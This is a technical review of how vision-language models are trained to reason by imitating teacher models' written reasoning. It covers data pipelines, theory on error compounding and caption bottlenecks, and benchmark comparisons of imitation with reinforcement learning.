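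*CoTZero* (Du, Shen and colleagues, 2026) extends the caption-based approach by starting from images alone. A vision-language model captioned each image, and a language model broke the caption into simple facts, such as which object is next to which. The pipeline turned these facts into yes-or-no questions with answers, merged them into longer questions, and used the breakdown of each longer question as its reasoning trace. A caption error can therefore enter the question, the answer and the trace together. In R1-Onevision, an independent reference answer might expose such an error, but in *CoTZero* the reference answer comes from the same caption.

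### Sampling many attempts from a stronger model

By late 2025, open vision-language models were strong enough to write the traces themselves, with the image as input. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *OpenMMReasoner*, collected about 103,000 questions, partly from LLaVA-CoT's own dataset, and had a stronger teacher model answer them. A rule and a language-model judge checked each final answer against the reference, and only traces that passed both checks went into the training set. In this method, called rejection sampling, the teacher ordinarily doesn't see the reference answer. The yield is consistent with that, since one round left about 59,000 traces and a teacher that had the answers would have passed far more often.

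The researchers then varied one part of the recipe at a time. The student was always Qwen2.5-VL-7B, and the scores are for three mathematics benchmarks.

| Training data | MathVision | MathVerse | MathVista | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 25.5 | 41.1 | 69.2 | 45.3 |
| Teacher Qwen2.5-VL-72B, one trace per question | 28.1 | 49.7 | 71.5 | 49.8 |
| Teacher Qwen3-VL-235B, one trace | 29.3 | 52.9 | 69.4 | 50.5 |
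| Same teacher, two traces | 30.8 | 54.4 | 72.9 | 52.7 |
| Four traces | 30.8 | 55.3 | 72.6 | 52.9 |
| Eight traces | 34.6 | 57.1 | 73.7 | 55.2 |
| Eight traces, very short ones removed | 33.0 | 56.0 | 73.6 | 54.2 |
| Eight traces, filtered by difficulty | 30.6 | 53.3 | 70.2 | 51.3 |
| Eight traces, plus mathematics with images | 34.3 | 57.5 | 74.9 | 55.6 |
| Eight traces, plus mathematics in text only | 35.3 | 57.2 | 74.2 | 55.6 |
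| Eight traces, plus both | 36.6 | 57.7 | 74.8 | 56.3 |

In the table, traces from either teacher raised the average by at least 4.5 points, but moving from a 72-billion-parameter teacher to a newer one with 235 billion added only 0.7 points. The larger teacher produced a student that did better on MathVerse but worse on MathVista. These results support a weaker claim than Zhang, Wu and colleagues' conclusion that the choice of teacher is crucial. The difference would probably be larger if the student were mainly absorbing the teacher's ability, although the comparison covers only two teachers from the same model family.

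The choice of questions can matter more than that. Bansal (2026), in *HoneyBee Data Recipes for Vision Language Reasoners*, found that average accuracy differed by up to 4% between students trained on different source datasets.

Going from one to eight traces per question had the largest effect, 4.7 points. Zhang, Wu and colleagues credit the variety of solutions, and they may be right, but the training set also grew from 59,000 traces to 583,000. If no question has more than eight traces, the larger set must cover at least 73,000 questions, some 14,000 more than the smaller one. The added questions would mostly be harder ones, which the teacher failed at first and solved later. Separating these explanations would take a control with the same number of traces but less variety, which the ablation doesn't include. The effects of the two filters are hard to attribute for a similar reason, since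 each filter removes data as well as variety.

Adding mathematics brought the dataset to its final 874,000 examples and raised the average to 56.3. Text-only problems helped as much as problems with images. Text-only problems can't teach a student to read a diagram, so their 0.4-point gain must come from something other than better perception, and it is small enough to be noise.

The gains are also smaller outside mathematics. The researchers scored some of the same models on a wider set of tests, including charts, logic puzzles and university-level questions. The added mathematics raised the average on this set from 49.2 to 49.4, because losses on logic and some other tests cancelled most of the gains. A single-trace model averaged 46.7 on this set, 2.5 points below the eight-trace model. Its mathematics scores almost exactly match those of the student with the older teacher, so part of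 this gap probably comes from a change of teacher.

A teacher that isn't shown the answer can't write towards it, which removes the main danger of the first method, but it can still reach the right answer by luck. If it can't solve a question with four options and guesses, each attempt has a 25% chance of passing. Over eight independent attempts, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.75⁸, or about 90%, so most such questions end up in the training set with a trace that reasons badly to the right option. More attempts also produce more good traces, so the overall proportion of lucky ones stays about the same. Real attempts by one model resemble each other more than independent guesses would, so the actual chance is probably below 90%.

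### Sending harder questions to stronger teachers

Running a very large model on every question is expensive, and easy questions may not need it. Lin, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *MMVistaReason*, reserved their large teachers for the hard ones. All the models involved belong to Alibaba's Qwen3.5 family, and the procedure works as follows:

1. A 4-billion-parameter model attempts each question four times. If it succeeds even once, the question drops out as too easy.
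2. A 9-billion-parameter teacher makes four attempts at each remaining question. A 27-billion-parameter model judges them, mainly on the final answer but also on whether the reasoning is consistent.
3. Questions with no accepted attempt go to a 27-billion-parameter teacher, and then to one with 122 billion. Those that defeat all three drop out.
4. If a teacher has several accepted attempts at a question, the one that makes the correct answer most probable goes into the training set.

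For the last step, Lin and colleagues take the reference answer a, with |a| tokens, and compute how probable the teacher finds it after reading the question x and a candidate trace r:

$$s(r) = \frac{1}{|a|} \sum_{t=1}^{|a|} \log p_{\text{teacher}}(a_t \mid x, r, a_{<t})$$

The method selects the trace with the highest score. Dividing by the answer's length keeps long answers from scoring lower just for being long. A high score means that the trace strongly supports the answer, which a false trace can do as well as a true one. The trace that misreads the umbrella chart would score well, since 55 − 35 clearly gives 20. Choosing traces by this score instead of at random raised average accuracy by only 0.29 points for a 4-billion-parameter student and 0.24 for a 9-billion-parameter one.

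The smallest teacher produced 354,886 of the 527,809 traces, the middle one 124,010 and the largest 48,913. The largest teacher handled the hardest questions, but its median trace was 670 tokens long, against 900 for the smallest. This set draws heavily on questions about computer screens and web pages, so for many of them the hard part may be finding the right spot in the image.

The procedure concentrates errors that come from wrong reference answers. When the reference answer is wrong, a competent small model will usually fail all four attempts, so the question goes to the teachers as a hard one. The teachers have twelve more attempts between them, and an attempt passes only if it makes a mistake that leads to the wrong reference answer. Lin and colleagues discard unsolved questions partly because some are faulty, but a faulty question stays in if one teacher matches its wrong answer.

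Lucky guesses add up in a similar way. Suppose no model in the chain can solve a four-option question, and every attempt is an independent guess. The question passes the first step about 32% of the time, and then a teacher almost always guesses the right answer, so about 31% of such questions get a trace. Repeated sampling would let in even more of them, but it would also keep up to eight good traces for every easy question. This procedure discards the easy questions and keeps one trace for each of the rest, so bad traces make up a larger share of the total. The judge may catch some of them because it considers consistency, but it is the same model as the middle teacher and may well accept reasoning it would have written itself.

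Lin and colleagues also trained students of three sizes on each teacher's traces separately and on all the traces together. A 4-billion-parameter base model averaged 66.6 over 15 benchmarks before training, 69.8 when trained on the largest teacher's 49,000 traces, and 70.8 when trained on all 528,000. Less than a tenth of the data produced about three-quarters of the gain. The 9-billion-parameter student averaged 72.3 whether it was trained on the middle teacher's 124,000 traces or on the full set.

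The most informative result comes from a teacher the same size as its student. Training on traces from the 9-billion-parameter teacher raised the 9-billion-parameter base model's score from 68.9 to 71.7, a gain of 2.8 points, compared with 3.4 from the full set. Lin and colleagues consider this gain limited because the middle teacher did better with a third as many traces. It still matters for understanding what imitation teaches, because most of the improvement didn't require a larger teacher. However, the teacher was a version of the same model that Alibaba had already trained to follow instructions, and it scored 72.1 itself. The student may have recovered, through the traces, what that earlier training had added.

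The benefit was also uneven across skills, much as with LLaVA-CoT. The 4-billion-parameter student gained 12 points on MathVerse, but its score on questions about everyday photographs fell from 75.2 to 73.9. It did improve at two perception skills, counting objects and locating items on a screen.

Lin and colleagues discard easy questions at the start, whereas filtering by difficulty lowered the OpenMMReasoner student's score by 3.9 points. These results don't necessarily conflict, because Lin and colleagues began with a larger pool and had more questions to spare, and they did not train a student on the easy questions for comparison.

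### Hidden reasoning and terms of use

GPT-4o has no separate reasoning phase, so the explanation it writes is all the reasoning text there is. OpenAI's later o1 model and its successors write a long private trace before they reply, and customers receive the reply and at most a summary of that trace. Google's Gemini 2.5 models also provide summaries. A rationale from such a model is an explanation written for a reader, and it may leave out much of the work. On the umbrella chart, the model might first read the February bar as 40 in its private trace, then check the gridlines and correct this to 45. Its explanation would include only the reading of 45, so a student that imitates it would get no practice at checking a reading.

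Such traces also reach projects that choose open teachers. Zhang, Wu and colleagues added mathematics data with images from a collection called MMR1. According to AlphaNeural's *MMR1 SFT* page, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash wrote the traces in MMR1's set of about 1.6 million examples.

Anyone who runs a model with downloadable weights can record every token it generates, including its reasoning, but developers have tended to train on tidier text. Yang and colleagues had DeepSeek-R1's full reasoning and rewrote it. The main teachers in OpenMMReasoner and MMVistaReason were "instruct" versions, which reply without a long reasoning phase, although Qwen3.5 also has a "thinking" mode that scores higher at the student models' sizes.

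Contracts also restrict the use of commercial models as teachers. In 2025, the terms of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google's Gemini service barred customers from using the services to develop competing models. It is less clear how far such terms bind someone who only downloads a published dataset of GPT-4o explanations. DeepSeek, by contrast, released R1 under the MIT licence and expressly allowed others to train models on its output.

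## Theory: what imitating written reasoning can and cannot transfer

There is one theoretical reason to expect a student model to gain ability by learning to write out steps, and four reasons to expect problems. Only parts of these arguments are proved, and most of the experiments behind them used text without images.

| Argument | Proved | Measured | Conjectural for images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written steps add computation | A network of fixed depth can solve more problems if it writes intermediate results | Small text-only transformers learned some serial tasks only with written steps | That typical visual questions need the extra computation |
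| Errors compound | Mistakes can grow with the square of the length, but need not if the student can match the teacher | Many language models make more mistakes after their own mistakes | How much accuracy this costs on visual traces |
| The answer is a tiny part of the loss | The arithmetic | Reweighting added 0.2 to 2.4 points on two image benchmarks | That the imbalance causes fluent but wrong reasoning |
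| Captions leave things out | A trace written from a caption depends on the image only through the caption and the answer | Only weak, indirect evidence | How much the missing detail harms the student |
| The teacher sees more than the student | A student can't tell apart images that its encoder represents identically | Fitting unknown facts made a language model worse at known ones | That details the student can't see have the same effect |

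### Written steps as extra computation

A transformer, the type of network behind nearly all current language models, has a fixed number of layers and runs through them once for each token it writes. If each step of a calculation depends on the result of the previous one, a single pass can complete only a limited number of steps. When the model writes down an intermediate result, the next pass can use it from the first layer.

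Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) proved a formal version of this intuition in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*. A transformer of fixed depth and fixed numerical precision can compute anything that a circuit of T logic gates can, provided it writes about T tokens first. In their construction, each token is the output of one gate. The attention layer looks up the gate's two inputs from earlier in the sequence, and a feed-forward layer combines them. Without written steps, the same kind of transformer is limited to AC⁰, the problems that constant-depth circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates can solve, so it cannot even decide whether a string of any length contains an odd number of ones.

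The gain from written steps is less certain for transformers whose precision grows slowly with input length. Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026) survey the current theorems in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*. Without written steps, these models can solve only problems in TC⁰, a class that also allows majority-vote gates. With enough steps, an idealised version can solve every problem that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. Researchers expect this polynomial-time class to be much larger than TC⁰, but as of August 2026 nobody had proved that it is larger at all.

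Li and colleagues also trained small transformers on tasks of this kind. One task was to combine a series of rearrangements of five objects, much like following the cups in a shell game. Models that answered directly mostly scored about 20%, the same as guessing. In a control condition, the models had the correct intermediate results as training targets but couldn't read them back as input, and they still didn't solve the task well. The benefit therefore came from using the written results, and not just from having more to learn from. (Hsieh and colleagues' students did benefit from rationales they never wrote at test time, so richer targets can help on other tasks.)

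The theorem concerns inputs that grow without limit, so it gives little reason to expect written reasoning to help with the umbrella chart, which needs only two readings and a subtraction. A single pass could combine neighbouring shuffles in pairs, so 8 shuffles would take three rounds and 1,000 would take ten. If each round used one layer, a 32-layer network could in principle follow 2³², or about four billion, shuffles. A better reason to expect a benefit on short problems is that training may never find this parallel method. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) reports that even a large model, DeepSeek-V3, failed at four steps of simple addition when it had to answer directly, while DeepSeek-R1, its reasoning version, managed over 100.

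If the argument is right, gains from imitation should concentrate on questions with many dependent steps. LLaVA-CoT fits this, since it improved most in mathematics and hardly at all in fine-grained perception. But the same pattern would appear if the base model could already do each step and learned only to write the steps down. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (Hu, Gu and colleagues, 2026), a survey, leans towards this second account. It cites evidence that trained reasoning models use about as many of their layers as their base models do, and that their gains come from longer contexts rather than more computation per token. If so, learning to reason and using existing abilities partly overlap, because a student model could solve new problems by chaining together steps it could already do.

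### Errors that build on each other

Exposure bias also affects programs that learn to act by copying an expert, a case Ross and Bagnell (2010) studied in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*. If the learner errs with probability ε in the situations the expert encounters, its extra loss over T steps can reach T²ε, because one mistake may lead to situations the learner never trained on (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010, *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*). On some problems, the extra loss does grow this fast.

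A simpler calculation shows why length matters. If a student gets each step right with probability 0.98, the chance that it gets 20 steps in a row right is

$$0.98^{20} \approx 0.67$$

The chance that every step is correct falls to a half after about 34 steps. Raising the accuracy of each step to 0.99 doubles that to about 69 steps, so small improvements in per-step accuracy greatly improve the chance of success on long problems.

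Sinha and colleagues point out that this calculation assumes that every step has the same accuracy, that mistakes are independent, and that the model never corrects itself. If the student caught and repaired half its mistakes before they affected anything else, the chance of success over 20 steps would rise to 0.99²⁰, or about 0.82. A student that goes wrong at every step after its first mistake makes about 3.7 wrong steps out of 20 on average, while one that recovers immediately makes 0.4. The final answer can also be correct despite a mistake, as when the student misreads both umbrella bars by the same amount.

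Sinha and colleagues tested the other assumptions by having models keep a running total. At every turn, the models had to look up a word in a list and add the number assigned to it. Nearly all got the first turn right, but the accuracy of even the best model in this test, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% within 15 turns. The researchers then varied the number of errors in the record of earlier turns. More errors in the record led to more errors later, even in larger models, but models trained to reason at length before replying were largely unaffected. Assuming a constant error rate is therefore too optimistic for some models, while models that reason at length may avoid part of the problem. *LEAD* (2026) also reports that accuracy falls quickly over long sequences of simple steps, even at larger scales.

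Imitation does not always compound errors, however. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) analysed training with the logarithmic loss, which supervised fine-tuning uses. They proved that the number of examples needed for a given quality doesn't have to grow with the length of the task. The proof assumes that the total score stays within a fixed range, that the complexity of the set of possible students is limited, and that this set includes one that matches the teacher exactly. In their tests on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, longer tasks did not make imitation worse.

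A small student often can't match a large teacher. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) proved in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* that errors can then grow with the length of the text. They measured error by squared Hellinger distance, which is 0 when two models produce identical distributions of text. Ignoring constant factors, if the best possible student is at a distance of 0.001 from the teacher, training on 200-token texts could produce a student at 0.2. The researchers name two common causes: distilling a strong teacher into a weaker student, and giving the teacher information that the student lacks. These causes apply when a teacher has better vision than the student or has been shown the answer.

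For images, this predicts that a student will do worse with its own traces than with accurate ones, and that the gap will widen as traces get longer. The rationale distillation experiment by Zhu and colleagues supports the first prediction, since their student did worse with its own rationales than with those from the tools, but it doesn't test the effect of length. Ross and colleagues addressed this problem by having the expert label situations that the learner had reached. On-policy distillation applies the same idea to language models.

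### How little of the loss falls on the answer

If a target text has 200 trace tokens and 3 answer tokens, all equally hard to predict, the answer contributes about 1.5% of the loss. Its actual share could be much smaller, because the answer is often easy to copy from the last line of the trace. If the average loss were 0.5 per trace token and 0.1 per answer token, the answer would contribute about 0.3%. This imbalance suggests that a student will learn to write fluent reasoning before it learns to answer correctly, and that giving the answer more weight will help.

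Perek, Wiesel and colleagues (2026), in *Balanced Thinking*, tried this in March 2026. They describe a training set in which the reasoning is on average 150 times as long as the answer. Their method, SCALe, averages the loss over the trace and over the answer separately, then adds the two averages:

$$\mathcal{L} = w_t\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{think}} + w_a\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{answer}}$$

The answer's weight w_a stays at 1, while the trace's weight w_t falls smoothly from 1 to 0.5 during training. With 200 trace tokens and 3 answer tokens, each answer token starts with about 67 times the weight of a trace token and ends with about 133 times. The tag that closes the reasoning counts as part of the answer, so training puts more weight on learning to stop.

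The researchers compared this with ordinary fine-tuning on science questions (ScienceQA) and on questions about diagrams (IconQA).

| Student | Benchmark | Base model | Ordinary fine-tuning | SCALe | Fall in unfinished replies (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6 7B | ScienceQA | 72.6 | 80.2 | 82.6 | 2.0 |
| LLaVA-1.6 7B | IconQA | 37.4 | 67.5 | 68.3 | 2.2 |
| Gemma 3 4B | ScienceQA | 77.7 | 85.8 | 85.9 | 0.9 |
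| Gemma 3 4B | IconQA | 36.7 | 64.8 | 65.8 | 0.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | ScienceQA | 80.6 | 85.0 | 85.5 | 0.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | IconQA | 69.0 | 71.4 | 71.9 | 0.1 |

SCALe helped in all six comparisons, by 0.9 points on average. When reinforcement learning followed, students that started with SCALe finished 0.7 to 3.5 points ahead of those that started with ordinary fine-tuning. SCALe alone also beat ordinary fine-tuning plus reinforcement learning in five of the six cases, with about a seventh of the training time.

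These gains are useful, but they don't suggest that loss imbalance is a major obstacle. Ordinary fine-tuning raised scores by 2 to 30 points despite the imbalance. Part of SCALe's benefit seems to come from finishing more replies. For LLaVA-1.6 on ScienceQA, the share of replies with no answer fell by 2.0 points while accuracy rose by 2.4. An ablation on Qwen2.5-VL-3B removed the imbalance without the gradual shift towards the answer by keeping both weights at 1 throughout. This added less than 0.2 points on either benchmark, well within sampling error.

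Perek and colleagues also give an example in which a student trained with ordinary fine-tuning fluently contradicted itself. It counted two gas planets out of eight, then concluded that half the planets were made of gas. The researchers attribute this error to the imbalance, which is plausible, but one example can't rule out a simple slip in arithmetic. Reweighting the answer also does not improve the accuracy of the readings that lead up to it. On the umbrella chart, "45" would still have the same weight as "reaches", and both would have less weight relative to the final "20". Reweighting might even encourage the student to guess the answer from the image and neglect the trace, though the experiment did not test for that.

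### What a caption leaves out

The traces in that experiment came from Vision-R1, a dataset for which DeepSeek-R1 worked from image descriptions, as it did for R1-Onevision. This limits what the traces can contain. Let I be the image, c its caption, q the question, a the reference answer and r the trace. If the writer of the trace never receives the image, then

$$p(r \mid I, c, q, a) = p(r \mid c, q, a)$$

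The model that writes the traces receives the caption, question and answer but not the image, so once those three are fixed, changing the image can't change the distribution of traces. This is true however well the model reasons. It can name a detail that the caption omits only by guessing, relying on what is typical, or working backwards from the answer.

Suppose the caption of the umbrella chart mentions that sales were higher in February than in March but gives no numbers, and that each bar's height can be any multiple of 5 from 5 to 60. Eight pairs of heights then differ by 20, from 25 and 5 up to 60 and 40. A writer who knows that the answer is 20 could use any of these pairs, but only 45 and 25 are the true heights. If the writer picks at random, seven out of eight traces will contain false readings and a correct answer.

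Hiding the answer from the writer doesn't solve this, because the final-answer filter still selects traces that match it. Of the 66 possible pairs in which February is higher, 8 give 20, so a writer choosing at random would reach 20 about 12% of the time. The filter would discard the other attempts, and again only one in eight of the surviving traces would be true.

Training on such traces is a problem even for a student that can read the chart perfectly. The fine-tuning loss is lowest when the student reproduces the distribution of its training text, which here means ignoring what it can see and giving each of the eight pairs the same probability. In practice, the student would also train on many accurate captions and might generalise from those.

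How much this matters depends on the image. A table converted to comma-separated values may lose almost nothing, but a photograph contains far more than any caption records. Caption-based traces should therefore help least with small visual details and spatial relations. R1-Onevision's fine-tuned student gained little on diagram problems, which fits this prediction, but other faults in the data could also explain the result. LLaVA-CoT's fine-grained perception also stayed flat, even though its teacher saw the images, so a flat perception score alone isn't evidence that the caption is the cause. A cleaner test would use the same teacher, questions and filter, and vary only whether the teacher receives the image or a caption.

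### When the teacher sees more than the student

Giving the teacher the image removes the caption bottleneck, but the teacher may then read details that the student's image encoder can't resolve. Suppose the student's encoder produces identical features for bars at heights 43, 44, 45, 46 and 47, all equally common, and the teacher reads each bar correctly. On a new image of one of these bars, the student can do no better than give each number a probability of 0.2. Its average loss at the token for the height can't fall below ln 5, or about 1.61, and whichever number it writes will be wrong four times out of five.

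The student also learns the teacher's confident tone. The teacher could see the bar, so it wrote "The February bar reaches 45" rather than saying the height was hard to read. Imitation then trains the student to state a precise number when it should express doubt. This follows from the training loss when the student's encoder produces identical features for different images. Real encoders usually lose some detail without erasing it entirely, and training can sometimes improve the encoder. Xu and colleagues trained all of LLaVA-CoT's parameters, so its visual limits were not strictly fixed, although its flat perception score suggests that they changed little.

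Researchers including Leo Gao (2021) and John Schulman (2023) had earlier made a similar argument about text models, suggesting that fine-tuning a language model on facts it doesn't know teaches it to state things without knowing them. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested this on Google's PaLM 2-S in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* They first asked the model each question with ten different sets of worked examples, taking its most likely answer and 16 random samples each time. If the model never gave the right answer, they classed the fact as unknown. They then fine-tuned the model on datasets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts, and tested it on other questions.

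The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. Once it did learn them, its accuracy on the test questions fell in a nearly straight line:

$$\text{accuracy} \approx 36.9 + 7.3\,k - 8.3\,u$$

Here k and u are the shares of the whole training set made up of known and unknown facts that the model has learned. If half the dataset is known and half unknown, a model that has learned only the known half should score about 40.6%. Learning the unknown half as well should lower its score to 36.4%.

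The damage extended to facts that the model had known very well. After the model trained only on unknown facts until it had memorised them all, its accuracy on those well-known facts was 55.8%. Stopping at the best point, usually after 5 to 10 passes through the data, kept it at 95.6%. At that point, removing the unknown examples from the mixed datasets made almost no difference, because the model had learned few of them. The most useful facts to train on were those the model got right some of the time, rather than those it always got right.

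Later findings are consistent with this. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) reports that a model fine-tuned on facts about new individuals learned those facts slowly, while its knowledge of earlier individuals deteriorated quickly. Mixing old facts into the training data only partly prevented this loss. According to a review of related experiments in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025), newly learned answers also become more likely in contexts where they are irrelevant.

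The corresponding prediction for images is that the student will make more false visual claims as it fits more details it can't see, and that a teacher with better vision could make this worse. This is still a conjecture, and the analogy with missing facts is imperfect. A model can store a missing fact in its parameters and use it later, but memorising the height of one blurred bar in a chart won't help it read another. But the same kind of blurred detail can recur in thousands of training images, which gives the student many chances to learn to guess.

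Most of the damage in Gekhman and colleagues' experiment came late in training, whereas LLaVA-CoT was trained for only three passes through its data. If images behave like facts, three passes may have been too few for the student to learn most of the unseen details. It could still have picked up the teacher's confident phrasing, which is far easier to learn because it recurs in almost every trace.

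## Comparisons of imitation, reinforcement learning and on-policy distillation

Developers often train a model to imitate a teacher's traces and then apply reinforcement learning, expecting the first stage to prepare the model for the second. Experiments have produced conflicting evidence on whether it does. In 2025, two projects fine-tuned the same 7-billion-parameter model on traces from stronger models. Its scores on visual mathematics fell by about half in one project and rose by about a quarter in the other.

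### Imitation that lowered scores

*SFT or RL?* (Chen, Tu and colleagues, April 2025) introduced a dataset called VLAA-Thinking. The researchers built it much as Yang and colleagues built R1-Onevision, with DeepSeek-R1 writing reasoning traces from GPT-4o's image descriptions. They then used GPT-3.5-turbo to remove phrases that mentioned a caption, and filtered the traces by their final answers. GPT-4o's captions for one set of geometry problems contained so many invented details that the researchers left that set out of the imitation data. About 47,000 of the final 126,000 imitation examples came from LLaVA-CoT's dataset instead.

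Some of DeepSeek-R1's traces contained self-correcting phrases such as "wait". Chen and colleagues took these as a sign of a hard question and drew most of their reinforcement learning questions from this group. To test how these phrases affect imitation, they also trained a student on 55,000 traces containing them. The averages below cover six benchmarks of visual mathematics and logic.

| Training of Qwen2.5-VL-3B | Average score |
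|---|---|
| None | 31.8 |
| Imitation, 25,000 traces | 21.6 |
| Imitation, 55,000 traces with self-correcting phrases | 21.3 |
| Imitation, 126,000 traces | 12.7 |
| Reward only | 35.4 |

Larger models did no better. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL lost 52.5% of its score on average after imitating the full set.

Chen and colleagues attribute these losses to "pseudo reasoning paths", text that copies the manner of an expert's reasoning, with long, hesitant and uninformative steps, some of them wrong, and self-corrections that are only for show. The printed examples fit this description, but the self-correcting phrases probably did little of the damage, because the researchers had removed traces containing them from the set of 126,000, and training on that set did the most harm. They also counted how often four such phrases appeared in the output of models trained by reward alone. They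 call these phrases authentic because no teacher supplied them, but the models that used them more did not reliably score higher.

Some of the falls look too large to be explained by a loss of reasoning ability alone. On the hardest benchmarks, such as We-Math and DynaMath, scores of the Qwen2.5-VL models fell by as much as 97.9%. The smaller model started at 13.2 on DynaMath, so such a fall would leave it at about 0.3. DynaMath asks several variants of each question, and the score used here counts a question only if the model gets every variant right, which magnifies any decline. Even so, a score near zero suggests that many replies never reached an answer the scoring program could use.

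### Reward training after imitation

For the reward stage, Chen and colleagues used group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO. It compares the reward R_i for each attempt at a question with the mean μ and the standard deviation σ of the rewards for the whole group of attempts:

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

Suppose a student makes eight attempts at the umbrella question, and two of them end in 20. With a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, μ is 0.25 and σ is about 0.43. Each right attempt gets a value of about 1.73, and each wrong one about −0.58. Training makes every token of the right attempts more likely and every token of the wrong ones less likely. If all eight attempts succeed or all eight fail, the group provides no signal. Imitation could therefore help by giving the student an occasional success on questions it always failed, but it could also make the student's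 attempts so similar that they succeed or fail together.

In Chen and colleagues' experiments, imitating reasoning traces before reward training lowered the final score. Reward training alone raised an instruction-tuned Qwen2-VL-7B from 28.8 to 32.5, but the model finished at 19.8 when it first imitated 25,000 traces. The researchers describe this as an average drop of 12.7%, but the figure matches the 12.7-point difference for this one model, which is 39% of its score with reward training alone. For a version without instruction tuning, imitating first lowered the final score by only 5.0 points, from 30.7 to 25.7. The average drop for the two models is 8.9 points.

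Imitating even 5,000 traces lowered the 3-billion-parameter model's final score by 13.5% on average, compared with reward training alone. During reward training, the average reward of the model that had imitated 10,000 traces rose from about 0.20 to about 0.35, while that of the model that had imitated none rose from 0.05 to 0.5. The early lead probably reflects practice with the required format, because a reply with no extractable answer received no reward. The other model soon learned that format through reward training.

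Reward training alone was not a reliable improvement either. The 2-billion-parameter Qwen2-VL went from 20.5 to 20.3, and the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL gained 2.4 points.

### The opposite result

Seven months later, Zhang and colleagues reported that OpenMMReasoner improved both after imitating 874,000 traces and after subsequent reinforcement learning on about 74,000 questions. They started from the same base model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The table compares their scores with those of Chen and colleagues' model, which was trained only with reinforcement learning. The two groups measured almost the same scores for the base model.

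| Benchmark | Base model | Reward only (Chen and colleagues) | Imitation (OpenMMReasoner) | Imitation, then reward (OpenMMReasoner) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MathVista | 69.2 | 68.0 | 74.8 | 79.5 |
| MathVision | 25.5 | 26.4 | 36.6 | 43.6 |
| MathVerse | 41.1 | 48.2 | 57.7 | 63.8 |
| DynaMath | 21.8 | 22.4 | 29.3 | 34.9 |
| LogicVista | 47.9 | 48.5 | 46.2 | 50.0 |

This shows that imitation doesn't have to block later reward training, but not that it helped, because Zhang and colleagues never applied their reward stage to the base model alone. Their questions, reward rule and training method also differed from those used for the reward-only column, and they trained for far longer. Chen and colleagues ran 49 steps with four attempts per question, or about 100,000 attempts. Zhang and colleagues ran 1,232 steps with 16 attempts per question, or about 2.5 million attempts if their batch size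 refers to the number of questions.

They did vary what the student imitated before the reward stage. After imitation, one student averaged 49.2 on a wider set of tests, and another, which differed only in having also imitated extra mathematics traces, averaged 49.4. After the same reward training, the first scored 51.0 and the second 54.3, a gap of 3.3 points. A student's score after imitation is therefore a poor guide to how good a starting point it is for reward training.

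The reward-training method also mattered. Those two runs used group sequence policy optimisation (GSPO), a variant of GRPO that weighs each reply as a whole instead of token by token. With another variant, DAPO, and only eight attempts per question, the student that had imitated the most traces fell from 49.4 to 45.6. A student that had imitated one trace per question rose from 46.7 to 49.2 with the same method and finished ahead. DAPO was unstable with so few attempts, so this reversal may be due more to a training failure than to the traces.

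The reward stage also improved performance on questions without images. On the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, the model's accuracy was 6.7% before training, 16.7% after imitation and 27.1% after reward training. The first gain is unsurprising because the imitation data included text-only mathematics. The reward stage used only questions with images, but better perception can't explain the second gain because the model was tested without images. That gain must come from better mathematics or from how the model organises its work.

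### Possible causes of the disagreement

The two projects differ in so many ways that no single comparison can explain their results, but other experiments help rule out some causes.

OpenMMReasoner's teacher saw the images, while DeepSeek-R1 worked from captions. Caption-based traces can teach a student to state things it cannot see. But when Yang and colleagues trained the same 7-billion-parameter model on such traces, its scores hardly changed. Missing images may explain why these traces help so little, but they don't explain why a model would lose half its score.

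GPT-3.5-turbo's rewriting is an even less likely cause. Chen and colleagues discarded examples whose length changed by more than 15 words, so most of the reasoning in the remaining traces was still DeepSeek-R1's.

The image encoder was also frozen during imitation, which would prevent the student from learning to see details that its traces mention. However, the untrained model scored 31.8 with the same image features, so although freezing can limit what a student gains from training, something else must have caused the drop in score.

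The number of traces per question doesn't account for the difference either, since a single trace per question was enough to improve OpenMMReasoner's student.

Answer format is harder to rule out. Zhang and colleagues told the model to put its answer between tags, used a rule to extract and check it, and turned to a language-model judge if the rule failed. They also allowed replies of up to 49,000 tokens. A student model that ends its replies unusually would score only slightly lower under this procedure, but could score much lower under a stricter one.

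The form of a model's replies can greatly affect its score. In experiments for Apertus 1.5, a family of open models from Swiss universities, Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned one model on text and another on text and images, both without reasoning traces (*From Open Text Models to Open Multimodal Reasoners*). The second model scored 35.5 points lower on MGSM, a set of multilingual school mathematics problems. It may not have become worse at arithmetic, because it usually wrote just the final number even though the prompt asked for a worked answer. Its median reply was four words, against 137 for the first model. When the researchers added reasoning traces to the same image and text data, the model wrote out its work again and scored 69.9, even with its separate reasoning phase switched off.

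Another possible explanation is how much the traces differed from the student's own writing. Chen and colleagues selected the 25,000 traces that were least predictable to two small Qwen models, one of which was the student. They expected harder examples to teach more, but this rule also favours text that the student would be unlikely to write. OpenMMReasoner's teacher, by contrast, came from the same model family as its student, so its traces were probably closer to the student's style. Neither project tested this explanation directly.

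### Memorising and generalising

Chen and colleagues' conclusion that reasoning develops through reward and not imitation agrees with an influential claim in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, January 2025). That paper compared supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on tasks whose rules or images changed between training and testing. It used Llama-3.2-Vision-11B, which is from the same family as LLaVA-CoT's base model.

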